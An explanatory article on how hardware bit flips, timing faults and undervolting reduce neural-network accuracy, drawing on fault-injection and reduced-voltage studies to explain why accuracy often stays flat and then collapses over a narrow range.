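# How hardware bit flips and timing faults reduce neural-network accuracy, and why the loss can be sudden

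## Hardware faults and how they enter a neural network's arithmetic

A neural network computes its output by combining an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, with a large set of numbers fixed during training. Computer chips store those numbers as bits and do the calculations in digital circuits, and both the memory and the circuits occasionally fail. A stray particle can turn a stored 0 into a 1. A circuit with too little voltage can run too slowly and pass on a sum before it is complete. Such an event is called a *fault*. The *error* is the resulting difference between the correct number and the number the network uses.

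Faults concern anyone who runs networks in orbit, in cars, on thousands of processors at once, or below the chip's specified voltage to save energy (*undervolting*). Some faults crash the machine, which is easy to notice. Others cause what Meta (2025) calls silent data corruption, in which the hardware miscomputes without leaving a detectable trace and the application continues with the wrong result.

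### One product, from memory to the next layer

Running a trained network on a new input, or *inference*, consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. A network has layers, and each layer has many small units called neurons. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, write the output of one neuron as

y = σ(w · x + b)

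Here x is the list of incoming numbers, w is a list of *weights* learned in training, b is a learned constant (the bias), and σ is a simple non-linear function. The neuron multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and applies σ. A common choice of σ, ReLU, replaces every negative total with zero. The outputs, or *activations*, are the inputs of the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

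*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple chip for this arithmetic. An 8-bit weight is loaded from memory into a register beside a multiplier. The multiplier receives an 8-bit activation from the left, multiplies it by the weight, and passes the activation to the next multiplier in the row. The product is added to a running total that moves down the column through 32-bit registers, which are wide enough not to overflow. At the bottom of the column, an accumulator sums these partial totals and adds the bias. The next stage shifts the result right by a few binary places, which divides it by a power of two, then rounds it and clips it to the 8-bit range of −128 to 127. A lookup table applies σ, and the result goes back to memory as input for the next layer.

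Suppose the weight is 50 and the activation is 20, so their product is 1,000. The rest of the sum comes to 600, which brings the accumulator to 1,600. Shifting right by five places divides this by 32, so the next layer receives 50. If a fault flips the bit worth 64 in the stored weight, the weight becomes 114, the product becomes 2,280, and the next layer receives 90. The error in the product is 64 times the activation, so it varies with the input and is zero when the activation is zero. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) gives multiplication by zero as an example of *masking*, in which an error disappears before it changes the output.

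A fault in the arithmetic itself affects the result more directly. If the lowest bit of the accumulator flips, 1,600 becomes 1,601 and the shift discards the difference. If the bit worth 1,048,576 flips, the total is far outside the 8-bit range and the clipping stage returns 127 instead of 50. Because each activation is passed along the row, a flip in its register corrupts every later product that uses it.

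Jonckers and colleagues flipped single register bits in a simulation of this chip and compared the answers with those from a fault-free run. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted class. Flips in the 32-bit accumulator changed it more often, and how often depended on the network. The rate was up to about 25% in a small three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, and at most about 2.5% in LeNet, a convolutional network that reads the same digits.

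Faults can also strike control logic, the circuitry that directs where and when each number moves, and they often stop the job. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that some of the crashes in its experiments came from flips in the state machine that sequences a layer's work. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of records from a system with 1,168 GPUs, the processors that run most large networks. More than 99% of errors in one control processor left the GPU in a state that made the user's job fail. When a job stops, there is no accuracy to measure. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) excluded control logic from their experiments, reasoning that it takes up little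 of the processor's area.

### How long the damage lasts

A brief fault in a multiplier corrupts one product. The multiplier computes the next product correctly, and the error doesn't carry over to later inputs unless it changed something the machine stores. If a bit flips in a stored weight, the network reads the wrong value for every input, and the error recurs until someone reloads the weight from a clean copy.

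Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, compared computation faults with weight faults in three language models by flipping one bit per trial, either in a freshly computed activation or in a stored weight. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the models' average score was 42.43% without faults. With a flip during the stage that processes the prompt, the average was 40.18% for computation faults and 38.23% for weight faults. The model generates a program one token at a time, and it uses the corrupted weight in computing every token.

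When the answer is short, a one-off computation fault can do more harm than a weight fault, even though the weight fault persists and has more chances to cause errors. In a multiple-choice test, the first generated token (a word or fragment of a word) determines the answer. On ARC, a set of science questions, a computation fault during the generation of that token cut average accuracy from 76.31% to 73.41%, while a weight fault cut it only to 75.82%.

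Some activations persist too. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier text in the key-value cache and reuses them for each new token, so a flip there lasts as long as the cache does. Huang and colleagues found that such flips lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points. Brief faults during training can also cause lasting errors. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-PRISM* that training discards a wrong activation after use but applies a wrong weight gradient (the computed correction to a weight) directly to the stored weights.

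In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) observed a lasting corruption in real hardware during a proton-beam experiment. A small image classifier labeled ten photographs repeatedly, in blocks of 100 answers. In one block the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the photographs showed a bird. A single lasting event had produced 39 wrong answers in about a second. The answers kept arriving at the usual pace, and the system log and the memory test gave no warning. The errors continued until the scheduled reload at the end of the block, which rewrote both the weights and the configuration of the chip's circuits, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was corrupted. The same test campaign recorded seven interruptions of the workload and two episodes of wrong answers.

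### Particles, weak cells and missed deadlines

A *transient fault*, or soft error, leaves the hardware undamaged. Vavelidou and colleagues list the usual causes as neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from the chip's packaging. Either can release enough charge inside a transistor to flip its state. Despite the name, the effects of a transient fault can last. A weight flipped by a neutron stays wrong until something rewrites it, even though the memory cell still works.

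Rewriting does not cure a *permanent fault*, which recurs in the same place while conditions stay the same. Manufacturing defects that slipped past factory testing cause some of these faults, and wear causes others. In the plainest case a bit sticks at 0 or at 1. (A bit stuck at 1 does no harm to a weight that happens to need a 1 there.)

Small manufacturing variations leave some memory cells less able to hold a bit at low voltage, and more cells fail as the voltage drops. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats the pattern of failing cells as fixed for a given chip at a given voltage, but random from one chip to the next. Two units of the same product, loaded with the same network, can therefore have different errors. *BERRY* (2023) also describes low-voltage flips that persist when the same location is repeatedly read and written.

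A *timing fault* occurs when a circuit has not finished computing by the clock's deadline, so whatever value is at its output is used as the result. This can happen without any defective cell. In the simplified formula that Sarmadi and colleagues use, a transistor's delay is inversely proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on. Undervolting lowers the supply voltage, and ageing raises the threshold voltage by about 50 millivolts over ten years, so both lengthen the delay. Heat speeds up the ageing.

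Ageing slows a circuit more when the supply voltage is lower. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, for example, and a supply of 0.8 volts, ageing that raises the threshold by 50 millivolts shrinks the difference between supply and threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 volts and lengthens the delay by 11%. At a supply of 0.6 volts, the same ageing shrinks the difference from 0.3 to 0.25 volts and lengthens the delay by 20%. Designers leave slack in the clock period for this, and faults begin when the added delay exceeds the slack.

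Timing faults also affect some bits more than others. Carries move from the low bits of a sum to the high bits, so the high bits tend to settle last, and the circuit simulations in *CREATE* (2026) showed frequent large timing errors in those bits. The fault categories overlap in some cases. Tyagi and colleagues, for example, class a worn transistor that switches too late only at certain voltages as a permanent fault, because the damage stays in place.

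Many memories store extra check bits, called an *error-correcting code* (ECC). The common kind corrects any single wrong bit in a block and detects any two, but it does not detect or correct a wrong result from a multiplier. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton test of Google's TPU chip in which errors in main memory triggered the ECC and halted the run, while errors in the logic and on-chip memory mostly produced wrong results without raising an error.

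### From a bit error rate to a number of flips

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores numbers. The simplest scheme stores each value as a small integer, with a scale that many values share. With a scale of 0.01, for example, the integer 50 stands for 0.5. Converting a network to such a compact form is called *quantisation*. The alternative, floating point, works like scientific notation in base two. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used 16-bit version, bfloat16. One *sign bit* gives plus or minus, eight *exponent bits* give a power of two, and seven *fraction bits* give the digits that this power multiplies. The number 6.5, for example, is +1.625 × 2². A flip among the exponent bits can change a value far more than a flip among the fraction bits.

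The standard measure of how many bits are wrong is the *bit error rate*. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REACH*, define it for memory as the probability that a returned bit differs from its intended value before any correction. Turning it into a count takes one multiplication. A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies 112 billion bits. At a rate of one in a billion, the expected number of flipped bits is

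7 × 10⁹ × 16 × 10⁻⁹ = 112

Even if every flip hits a different weight, only about one weight in 62 million is damaged. If the flips are independent, any one copy will usually have 112 flips, give or take about 20.

At much lower rates, the average describes individual copies poorly. A rate of one in a trillion gives an expected 0.11 flips per copy, so about nine in ten copies have no flips and nearly all the rest have exactly one. The average accuracy at that rate is therefore mostly the accuracy of undamaged networks.

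Hardware faults can flip bits in activations as well as weights. Ko and colleagues injected faults into a language model with about 1 billion weights, which computed about 156 billion activations per trial. They let a single bit position in each number flip at a rate of 10⁻¹¹. This produced an average of about 1.5 flips per trial, compared with the 0.01 expected if only the weights had been exposed. Interpreting a bit error rate therefore requires knowing which bits it covers. The rate also doesn't indicate how long each flip lasts.

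### Measuring the loss

*Accuracy* is the share of a network's answers that are correct. *Chance level* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on four-way multiple choice and 10% on a test with ten equally common classes. A network that answers "bird" every time also scores 10% on such a test, so a chance-level score can come from random answers or from the same answer repeated. On tasks without a short list of options, such as writing code, chance level is close to zero.

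Natural faults are too rare and too hard to observe for most experiments, so researchers use *fault injection*, in which they change bits on purpose, usually in simulation, and measure the effect. A particle beam is more realistic but, as Jonckers and colleagues note, reveals little about what happens inside the chip. Fault-injection experiments differ in ways that affect their results. Huang and colleagues flip one bit per trial, while Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, set a bit error rate, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, and repeat each setting ten times. For the 7-billion-weight network above, one flip corresponds to a rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹², near the bottom of that range.

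When experiments gradually raise the fault rate, accuracy tends to stay nearly flat over a wide range of rates, then fall steeply over a narrow one. In tests by Ko and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy essentially unchanged up to a rate of 10⁻⁹, but by 10⁻⁷ most runs scored near zero. The language model Llama-3.1-8B lost noticeable accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰ and was at chance level in every trial by 10⁻⁹.

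Lowering the voltage of real chips gives similar results. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020) reports tests of image classifiers on reprogrammable chips. On average, the classifiers showed no loss of accuracy down to 570 millivolts (the *minimum safe voltage*), and the chips stopped responding at 540 millivolts (the *crash voltage*), so the whole decline in accuracy took place within 30 millivolts.

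As bit flips accumulate one by one, accuracy often holds steady and then collapses. This is not obvious from the path of a single product, because masking removes many flips and each remaining one alters one sum among billions.

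## The case that networks lose accuracy gradually

Researchers have long expected a damaged network to get slightly worse with each fault, a pattern called *graceful degradation*. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the evidence for this belief, including an experiment in which an image classifier with 2.5 million weights lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of them, or about one in a thousand.

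### Small errors in a large sum

Training spreads an ability, such as recognising cats, over many weights. Each neuron also adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so a modest error in one weight usually changes the total by a small fraction.

Errors in several weights also partly cancel, because some push the sum up and others push it down. Suppose 1,000 products are each wrong by 1. The sum would be wrong by 1,000 if every error had the same sign, but it is typically wrong by only about √1,000, or 32, if the signs are random and independent. Four times as many such errors would only double the typical error in the sum.

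The remaining error often doesn't change the answer, because a classifier reports only the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 9.1 for "cat" and 6.4 for "dog", errors have to close a gap of 2.7 before the answer changes. This gap varies between photographs. As errors grow, the classifier mislabels photographs with narrow gaps first and those with wide gaps much later, so accuracy should decline gradually.

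All of this assumes that errors are small, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. A flip in a high exponent bit can violate the first assumption by causing an error too large for the other terms in the sum to cancel.

### Deleting weights from trained networks

Early evidence of redundancy came from attempts to make networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), trained a network with 2,578 adjustable weights to read handwritten digits, then deleted weights by setting them to zero. To choose which ones, they estimated how much each deletion would raise the training error E. Training ends near a minimum of E, where the slope is zero, so a small change in the weights affects E mainly through its curvature:

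δE ≈ ½ Σ hₖ (δuₖ)²

Here δuₖ is the change in weight k, and hₖ measures how sharply E curves as that weight changes. Because the change is squared, an error half as large increases E by only a quarter as much.

The formula also adds up the damage from each deletion as if the deletions were independent. This worked well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the harm from losing one weight increasingly depended on which others were already gone. When Le Cun and colleagues retrained the network after the deletions, it performed almost as well with 60% of its weights missing.

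Hardware faults are less selective than pruning. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights at random, performance was so bad that they could not plot it on the same scale. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) reported that even the earlier method, which chose weights deliberately, often removed the wrong ones. So the 60% figure shows that a network can work with far fewer weights if someone carefully chooses which to remove and retrains the rest, but it is little evidence of how well a network tolerates losing weights by accident.

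Training with simulated faults may account for much of the apparent resilience. *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (Givaki, Salami and colleagues, 2020) simulated faulty memory throughout training, which allowed the network to adapt. A small digit-recognition network kept high accuracy up to a fault rate of about 25%, and its accuracy broke down at a rate somewhere between 30% and 40%. The ResNet-50 that Ko and colleagues tested was not trained with faults, and most of its runs scored near zero at a fault rate of one in ten million. The two networks also differ in size and task, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from training.

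### How errors disappear inside a network

Some errors vanish completely. If an error changes a neuron's total from −30 to −12, for example, ReLU outputs zero either way.

A *mixture-of-experts* language model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Huang and colleagues compared such a model with a smaller one from the same family that uses all its weights every time. A flipped weight during prompt processing lowered accuracy on the ARC science questions by 0.66 percentage points in the mixture-of-experts model and 1.38 in the other. Only 20–30% of the experts were active, so many flips landed in weights that the model never used. Flips in newly computed activations lowered accuracy by similar amounts in the two models, 1.30 and 1.12 points respectively, because idle experts produce no activations for a fault to corrupt.

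*Normalisation*, which rescales a list of activations to a standard typical size, can shrink an error without removing it. A simple version divides every entry by the list's root mean square. In a list of 1,000 entries, each equal to 1 or −1, an error that turns one entry from 1 into 2 raises the root mean square by only 0.15%, so the other entries barely change. If the error turns that entry into 1,000 instead, the root mean square rises to about 32. Normalisation then cuts the bad entry to about 32, but it also shrinks the 999 good ones to about 0.03 in magnitude.

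The size of the errors may explain why two studies of language models seem to disagree about normalisation. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the instructions a GPU was executing. When a flip altered the output of a normalisation step, the model's final output was wrong in generally less than 2% of cases, the lowest share of any component they examined. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, injected large errors just before normalisation and found that these points were among the most sensitive in the network. A few large errors at these points ruined the result, but many small ones did little harm.

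A network with *residual connections* can pass information around a damaged layer, because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead training to build many short, overlapping paths through the network, so that no single path is essential. However, deleting a layer is fairly mild damage, because a deleted layer adds zero to the running total, while a faulty one can add an enormous number.

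In experiments by Chai and colleagues, a single bit flip was masked in 78.3% of runs, averaged over six models, meaning that the output was exactly the same as without the fault. With eight flips, this fell to 14.4%. If each flip independently had a 78.3% chance of being masked, all eight would be masked in 0.783⁸, or 14.1%, of runs. The measured figure is almost the same, so the eighth flip seems to have been about as likely to affect the run as the first. Most of the bad outcomes with many flips were crashes, though, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

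### One flipped bit in a language model

The broadest test of gradual loss in language models is the study by Huang and colleagues. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, which have between 3.8 billion and 8.5 billion weights, on nine multiple-choice tasks and four that required writing out a program or the solution to a maths problem. In each trial, they flipped one bit in a weight or an activation while the model was processing the prompt, generating the first token, or generating a random later token. They ran ten trials per question for each setting. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so without a fault they would give the same answer every time.

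Averaged over the three models, the largest loss on multiple-choice tasks was 4.25 percentage points. It came from activation flips during the first token on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The largest loss on generative tasks was 5.01 points and came from weight flips at the same stage on the HumanEval programming tasks, where accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.4%. Flips after the first token had almost no effect on multiple-choice results, because the first token had already determined the answer.

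A drop of 5 percentage points is a larger relative loss when the starting score is low. Gemma's score on HumanEval fell from 32.2% to 26.9%, so it lost about one in six of the programs it would otherwise have got right.

Huang and colleagues also flipped two bits in the same weight. Across the thirteen tasks, Phi averaged about 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two. The second flip lowered accuracy slightly more than the first, which is close to the steady decline that graceful degradation predicts. But if every further flip lowered accuracy by another 1.5 to 2 points, a few dozen flips would reduce it to zero. Phi has about 61 billion bits, so this would happen at a bit error rate below one in a billion.

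A weak starting score can make a network look tougher than it is. On XCOPA, a two-option test that includes languages such as Haitian Creole, the three models averaged only 55.7%, and the largest average loss was 1.4 points. Suppose a fault replaces a share p of the answers with random guesses. Accuracy then falls from A to

A − p(A − c)

where c is the chance level. If p is 10% and c is 50%, a score of 83.7% falls by 3.4 points, while a score of 55.7% falls by only 0.6. Huang and colleagues accordingly warn against reading much into results where the undamaged model performs poorly. Their main finding survives this objection, since BoolQ and several of the other tests had baselines well above chance.

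### What the average leaves out

A more serious problem is that all these figures are means. Suppose random flips lower a network's mean score on a test with four answer choices from 80% to 77%. Every damaged copy might score 77%, or 17 copies in 18 might still score 80% while the last scores 25%, the same as guessing. Only the first case is graceful degradation in the usual sense.

At least some networks behave more like the second. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Each trial flipped bits at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000, or on the order of 200,000 flips for a model of this size. Most trials stayed close to normal performance, which is strong evidence of redundancy. But in 26 of them, or 5.2%, the model's *perplexity* rose above 100. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a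 value of 100 is as bad as choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.) In representative cases, a single one of the flips was enough to reproduce the collapse, so those copies failed because of one unlucky bit rather than because they had run out of redundancy.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, found a similar split in *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools over several steps. They flipped two random bits in one weight and left them flipped for the whole task. On HomeBench, a set of smart-home commands, the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but its average output length rose by 51.3% because in a few runs the model repeated a single token until it reached the length limit. Across the study's three benchmarks, such "token storms" accounted for 96% of the extra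 output.

Working in steps helped with milder errors. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with several rounds of tool use, the same model still completed the task in 24.4% of the runs where a fault caused a malformed tool call. It could detect that its action had not taken effect, or check the call against the tool's specification, and try again. It never recovered from a token storm, partly because the benchmark ends a run when the model stops producing valid actions.

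Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which flipping a particular bit would reduce accuracy by more than 90%. Random flips may seldom hit the worst bits, so those bits barely change the average loss. For someone running a single copy of a network, the chance of a collapse may matter more than the average loss, and redundancy offers little protection against one.

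### Weights in undervolted memory

Real chips also show gradual accuracy loss, at least for a small network. In *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2020) ran a digit-recognition network with about 1.5 million weights and an accuracy of 97.44% on four boards with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs). They lowered the voltage of only the on-chip memory that held the weights, in steps of 10 millivolts.

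No bits failed until the voltage had been lowered by an average of 405 millivolts from the standard 1 volt. Over roughly the next 20 millivolts, bits failed but accuracy didn't change. This range ended at the minimum safe voltage, which averaged 575 millivolts, where the network had about 1.4 faults per million bits.

Below the minimum safe voltage, accuracy fell only slightly. On the worst board, the memory had 334.7 faults per million bits at the crash voltage of 540 millivolts, and the accuracy loss was 3.46%. The network still read about 94 digits in 100 correctly. On the best board, the memory had 36.9 faults per million bits at the crash voltage, and the loss was 0.28%. The worst board had about nine times the fault rate of the best and about twelve times the loss, so the loss was roughly proportional to the fault rate.

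Several features of the experiment helped the network keep its accuracy. The multipliers ran at their normal voltage, so timing faults were not expected in them. The weights were in a fixed-point format, which has no exponent bits. The faults were also concentrated in a few memory blocks. On the worst board, 1.8% of the blocks contained more than 90% of the faults, so most weights were unaffected. The boards stopped responding at around 535 millivolts, so Salami and colleagues could not observe the effect of an even higher fault rate.

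## The case that falling voltage makes the loss exponential

The digit-recognition network on undervolted boards lost less than 4 percentage points of accuracy before the boards stopped responding. When the same research group ran larger image classifiers on newer boards, accuracy fell from normal to random within about 30 millivolts. If each small drop in voltage multiplies the number of faults, accuracy can fall this steeply even when each additional fault does the same modest damage.

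### Circuits that miss the clock

Lower voltage slows transistors because they carry less current. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the delay t of a logic gate as

t ∝ V / (V − Vₜₕ)^α

Here V is the supply voltage, Vₜₕ is the threshold voltage, and α is a property of the transistor, typically between 1 and 2. Suppose the threshold is 400 millivolts and α is 1.5. Lowering the supply by 30 millivolts, from 850 to 820, then lengthens the delay by 7%. The same drop from 570 to 540 millivolts lengthens it by 27%.

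Within each clock period, a signal passes through a chain of gates whose delays add up. Lowering the voltage gradually lengthens these delays. As long as the slowest chain finishes within the clock period, every result is correct and the network loses no accuracy. Timing faults begin once that chain takes longer, so a smooth slowdown can cause errors to start abruptly. If many chains have similar delays, errors then increase quickly, because each further drop in voltage makes more chains too slow.

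Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, calculated these delays for a simulated grid of 1,024 multiply-and-add units. The fastest safe clock was 2.1 GHz at 0.7 volts, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 volts and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 volts. Allowing for manufacturing variation in the threshold voltage reduced it to 1.0 GHz at 0.5 volts and 0.4 GHz at 0.4 volts.

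Such a grid also tolerates slow chains less well than a general-purpose processor, which may use its slowest chain only for rare sequences of instructions. Maras and colleagues point out that the units in a grid constantly repeat the same operation and so keep using their slowest chains. If one of these chains becomes too slow, it causes errors repeatedly.

### Why the highest bits tend to fail first

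The slowest chains in that design were in the adders that keep the running totals. Adding two binary numbers can produce a carry that travels from a low bit to the top of the sum. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, adding −3 (11111101) and 5 (00000101) gives 2 (00000010). A carry has to travel through the top five bits, changing each from 1 to 0. If the clock samples the result before the carry reaches the top two, the register records 11000010, which is −62.

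*CREATE* derives its high-bit errors from a timing analysis of 8-bit multipliers feeding 24-bit accumulators, in a manufacturing process with a normal supply of 0.9 volts. At 0.85 volts, these errors were far larger than the values the network normally computes, while errors in the low bits stayed within the normal range. The analysis covers only computation and assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory.

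Maras and colleagues found a similar pattern in their newer design at 0.5 volts. Without manufacturing variation, errors occurred almost only in the top seven of the accumulator's 24 bits. With strong variation, they began as low as the 12th bit. A faster clock also left fewer bits reliable. All 24 were reliable at 1.0 GHz, but only the lowest 19 were at 1.4 GHz and the lowest 11 at 2.0 GHz.

When Maras and colleagues injected errors with this distribution into the image classifier ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 0%, even when only one unit in the grid was faulty. This is evidence against the idea that each fault does modest damage. A single slow unit can produce many errors, and they are the large errors that redundancy handles worst.

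Timing faults don't always hit the bits that matter most. Omidi and colleagues ran about a billion repeated multiplications on a real GPU at the lowest voltage at which it was stable. Nearly all the flips were in the fraction bits of the floating-point results rather than the exponent bits, and a trained classifier was almost as accurate as at normal voltage. The fraction bits may have flipped more often because a floating-point multiplier computes them with a long multiplication, which takes more time than the short addition that produces the exponent. The GPU may also have become unstable before larger errors could appear.

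### Memory cells with different breaking points

On-chip memory usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Four of them form two inverters that hold the bit by each driving the other's input, and the other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *MATIC*, explain that small mismatches between the transistors bias each cell towards either 0 or 1. Reading a cell disturbs it slightly. At normal voltage the inverters overcome the disturbance, but at a low enough voltage a read can flip the cell into the state it is biased towards. Every later read then returns the same wrong value.

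A slower clock doesn't prevent this kind of failure, but it does prevent the kind in which the chip samples the memory's output wires before they have settled.

The voltage at which a cell becomes unreliable varies from cell to cell. Suppose, for illustration, that these voltages follow a bell curve with an average of 400 millivolts and a standard deviation of 25. About one cell in a billion fails at 550 millivolts, 290 in a billion at 525, 32 in a million at 500, and 1.3 in a thousand at 475. The first failures come from a few exceptionally weak cells, and each further drop in voltage reaches a part of the curve with many more cells.

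This growth isn't strictly exponential, because the factor it multiplies by shrinks at each step (about 290, 110 and 43 in this example) instead of staying the same. Over a short range of voltages, though, the difference is hard to see.

Measurements of real memories show similarly steep growth:

- **On-chip memory in a 14-nanometre process.** Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, report that the average bit error rate of 32 memory arrays rose exponentially below the lowest error-free voltage. Cells that failed at one voltage generally also failed at lower ones, so new faults added to the old ones.
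- **On-chip memory in FPGAs.** Salami, Unsal and Cristal (2018), in *Fault Characterization Through FPGA Undervolting*, saw no faults down to 0.61 volts. At 0.54 volts, the worse of their two boards had 652 faults per million bits, and this number hardly changed over 100 repeated tests.
- **High-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips beside many AI processors.** Nabavi Larimi, Cristal Kestelman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling*, saw the first flips at 0.97 volts. The number then grew exponentially until, at about 0.84 volts, practically every bit was faulty.

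The high-bandwidth memory held 8 gigabytes, or about 69 billion bits. If between one and a thousand of them flipped at 0.97 volts and all of them had failed by 0.84 volts, the number of faults must have grown tenfold, on average, for every drop of 12 to 17 millivolts. This exponential growth had to stop at 0.84 volts because no bits were left to fail.

Lowering the voltage doesn't make errors rise this steeply in every memory. In circuit simulations for *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026), a study of chips for radio networks, the memory error rate was 0.25% at 1.0 volts and 1.5% at 0.8 volts, only a sixfold increase for a 200-millivolt drop. If the voltages at which cells fail follow a bell curve, growth this slow would mean that they are spread over a very wide range.

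### Five image classifiers on three boards

The best-known evidence for an exponential loss of accuracy comes from *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, by Salami, Onural and colleagues. They ran five image classifiers on three boards of the same model, with a normal supply of 850 millivolts. The networks used 8-bit integers and read their weights from a separate memory chip. The researchers lowered the voltage supplied to the multipliers, the other logic and the wiring between them, so the experiment mainly tested how low voltage affects computation.

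The average minimum safe voltage, 570 millivolts, was two-thirds of the normal voltage. Below it, accuracy declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply near the crash voltage of 540 millivolts, where the classifiers gave random answers. This means accuracy fell from 68.8% to about 0.1% for ResNet-50, which chose among 1,000 classes, and from 92.5% to about 50% for AlexNet, which only told cats from dogs.

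The averages hide large differences between boards. The minimum safe voltage varied by 31 millivolts from board to board, about as much as the gap between the average safe voltage and the average crash voltage. One board could therefore work perfectly at a voltage where another was close to failure. For the same reason, a curve averaged over the three boards would look smoother than any single board's curve.

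Salami, Onural and colleagues use the word "exponential" descriptively. They refer to an exponentially increasing loss of accuracy in their introduction and an exponential reduction in accuracy in their list of contributions, but they fit no exponential curve and report no growth rate. The two phrases describe different shapes. An exponentially increasing loss starts slowly and speeds up, while an exponentially decaying accuracy falls fastest at the beginning. The detailed results show a gradual decline followed by a sharp drop, which resembles the first shape, but many other steep curves would look much the same over 30 millivolts.

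The group also uses "exponential" for much milder losses. In *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories*, Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman (2019) describe an exponential increase in the error rate of a digit-recognition network, which rose from 2.56% to 6.15% at the crash voltage. The word describes how the loss grows, so a loss called exponential may still be only a few percentage points when the chip stops.

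Omidi and colleagues give an exponential formula for the probability of a fault, approximately e^(−β(V − Vₘᵢₙ)), where Vₘᵢₙ is the minimum stable voltage and β is a constant that depends on the hardware. They don't fit it to data either. Taken literally, it gives a fault probability of 100% at the minimum stable voltage, where their GPU still classified images almost normally. The formula is best read as a rough description of how quickly faults increase as voltage falls.

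### How a proportional loss can look like a cliff

The argument combines two relationships. Suppose the fault rate p grows exponentially as the voltage V falls below Vₘᵢₙ, now the minimum safe voltage:

p = p₀ · e^(k(Vₘᵢₙ − V))

Here p₀ is the fault rate at the minimum safe voltage, too low to cause a visible loss, and k sets how fast it grows. Suppose also that the loss of accuracy, L, is simply proportional to the fault rate, so that L = a · p for some constant a. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

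L = a · p₀ · e^(k(Vₘᵢₙ − V))

The loss is exponential in voltage, although it is linear in faults.

In this invented example, a classifier has an accuracy of 90% and a chance level of 10%, and every 5-millivolt drop in voltage multiplies the number of faults by ten.

| Supply voltage (mV) | Faults per billion operations | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 570 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 565 | 10 | 0.001 |
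| 560 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 555 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 550 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 545 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 540 | 1,000,000 | 80 |

The accuracy loss is proportional to the number of faults in every row except the last, where the formula gives a loss of 100 points but the classifier can lose only 80 before it reaches chance level. Of those 80 points, 79 disappear over the final 10 millivolts, even though nothing special happens inside the network at 550 millivolts.

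The example also shows that the minimum safe voltage depends partly on the test. With 10,000 test images, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so the loss would first become visible at around 560 millivolts. With 100 times as many images, it could be visible at 570 millivolts.

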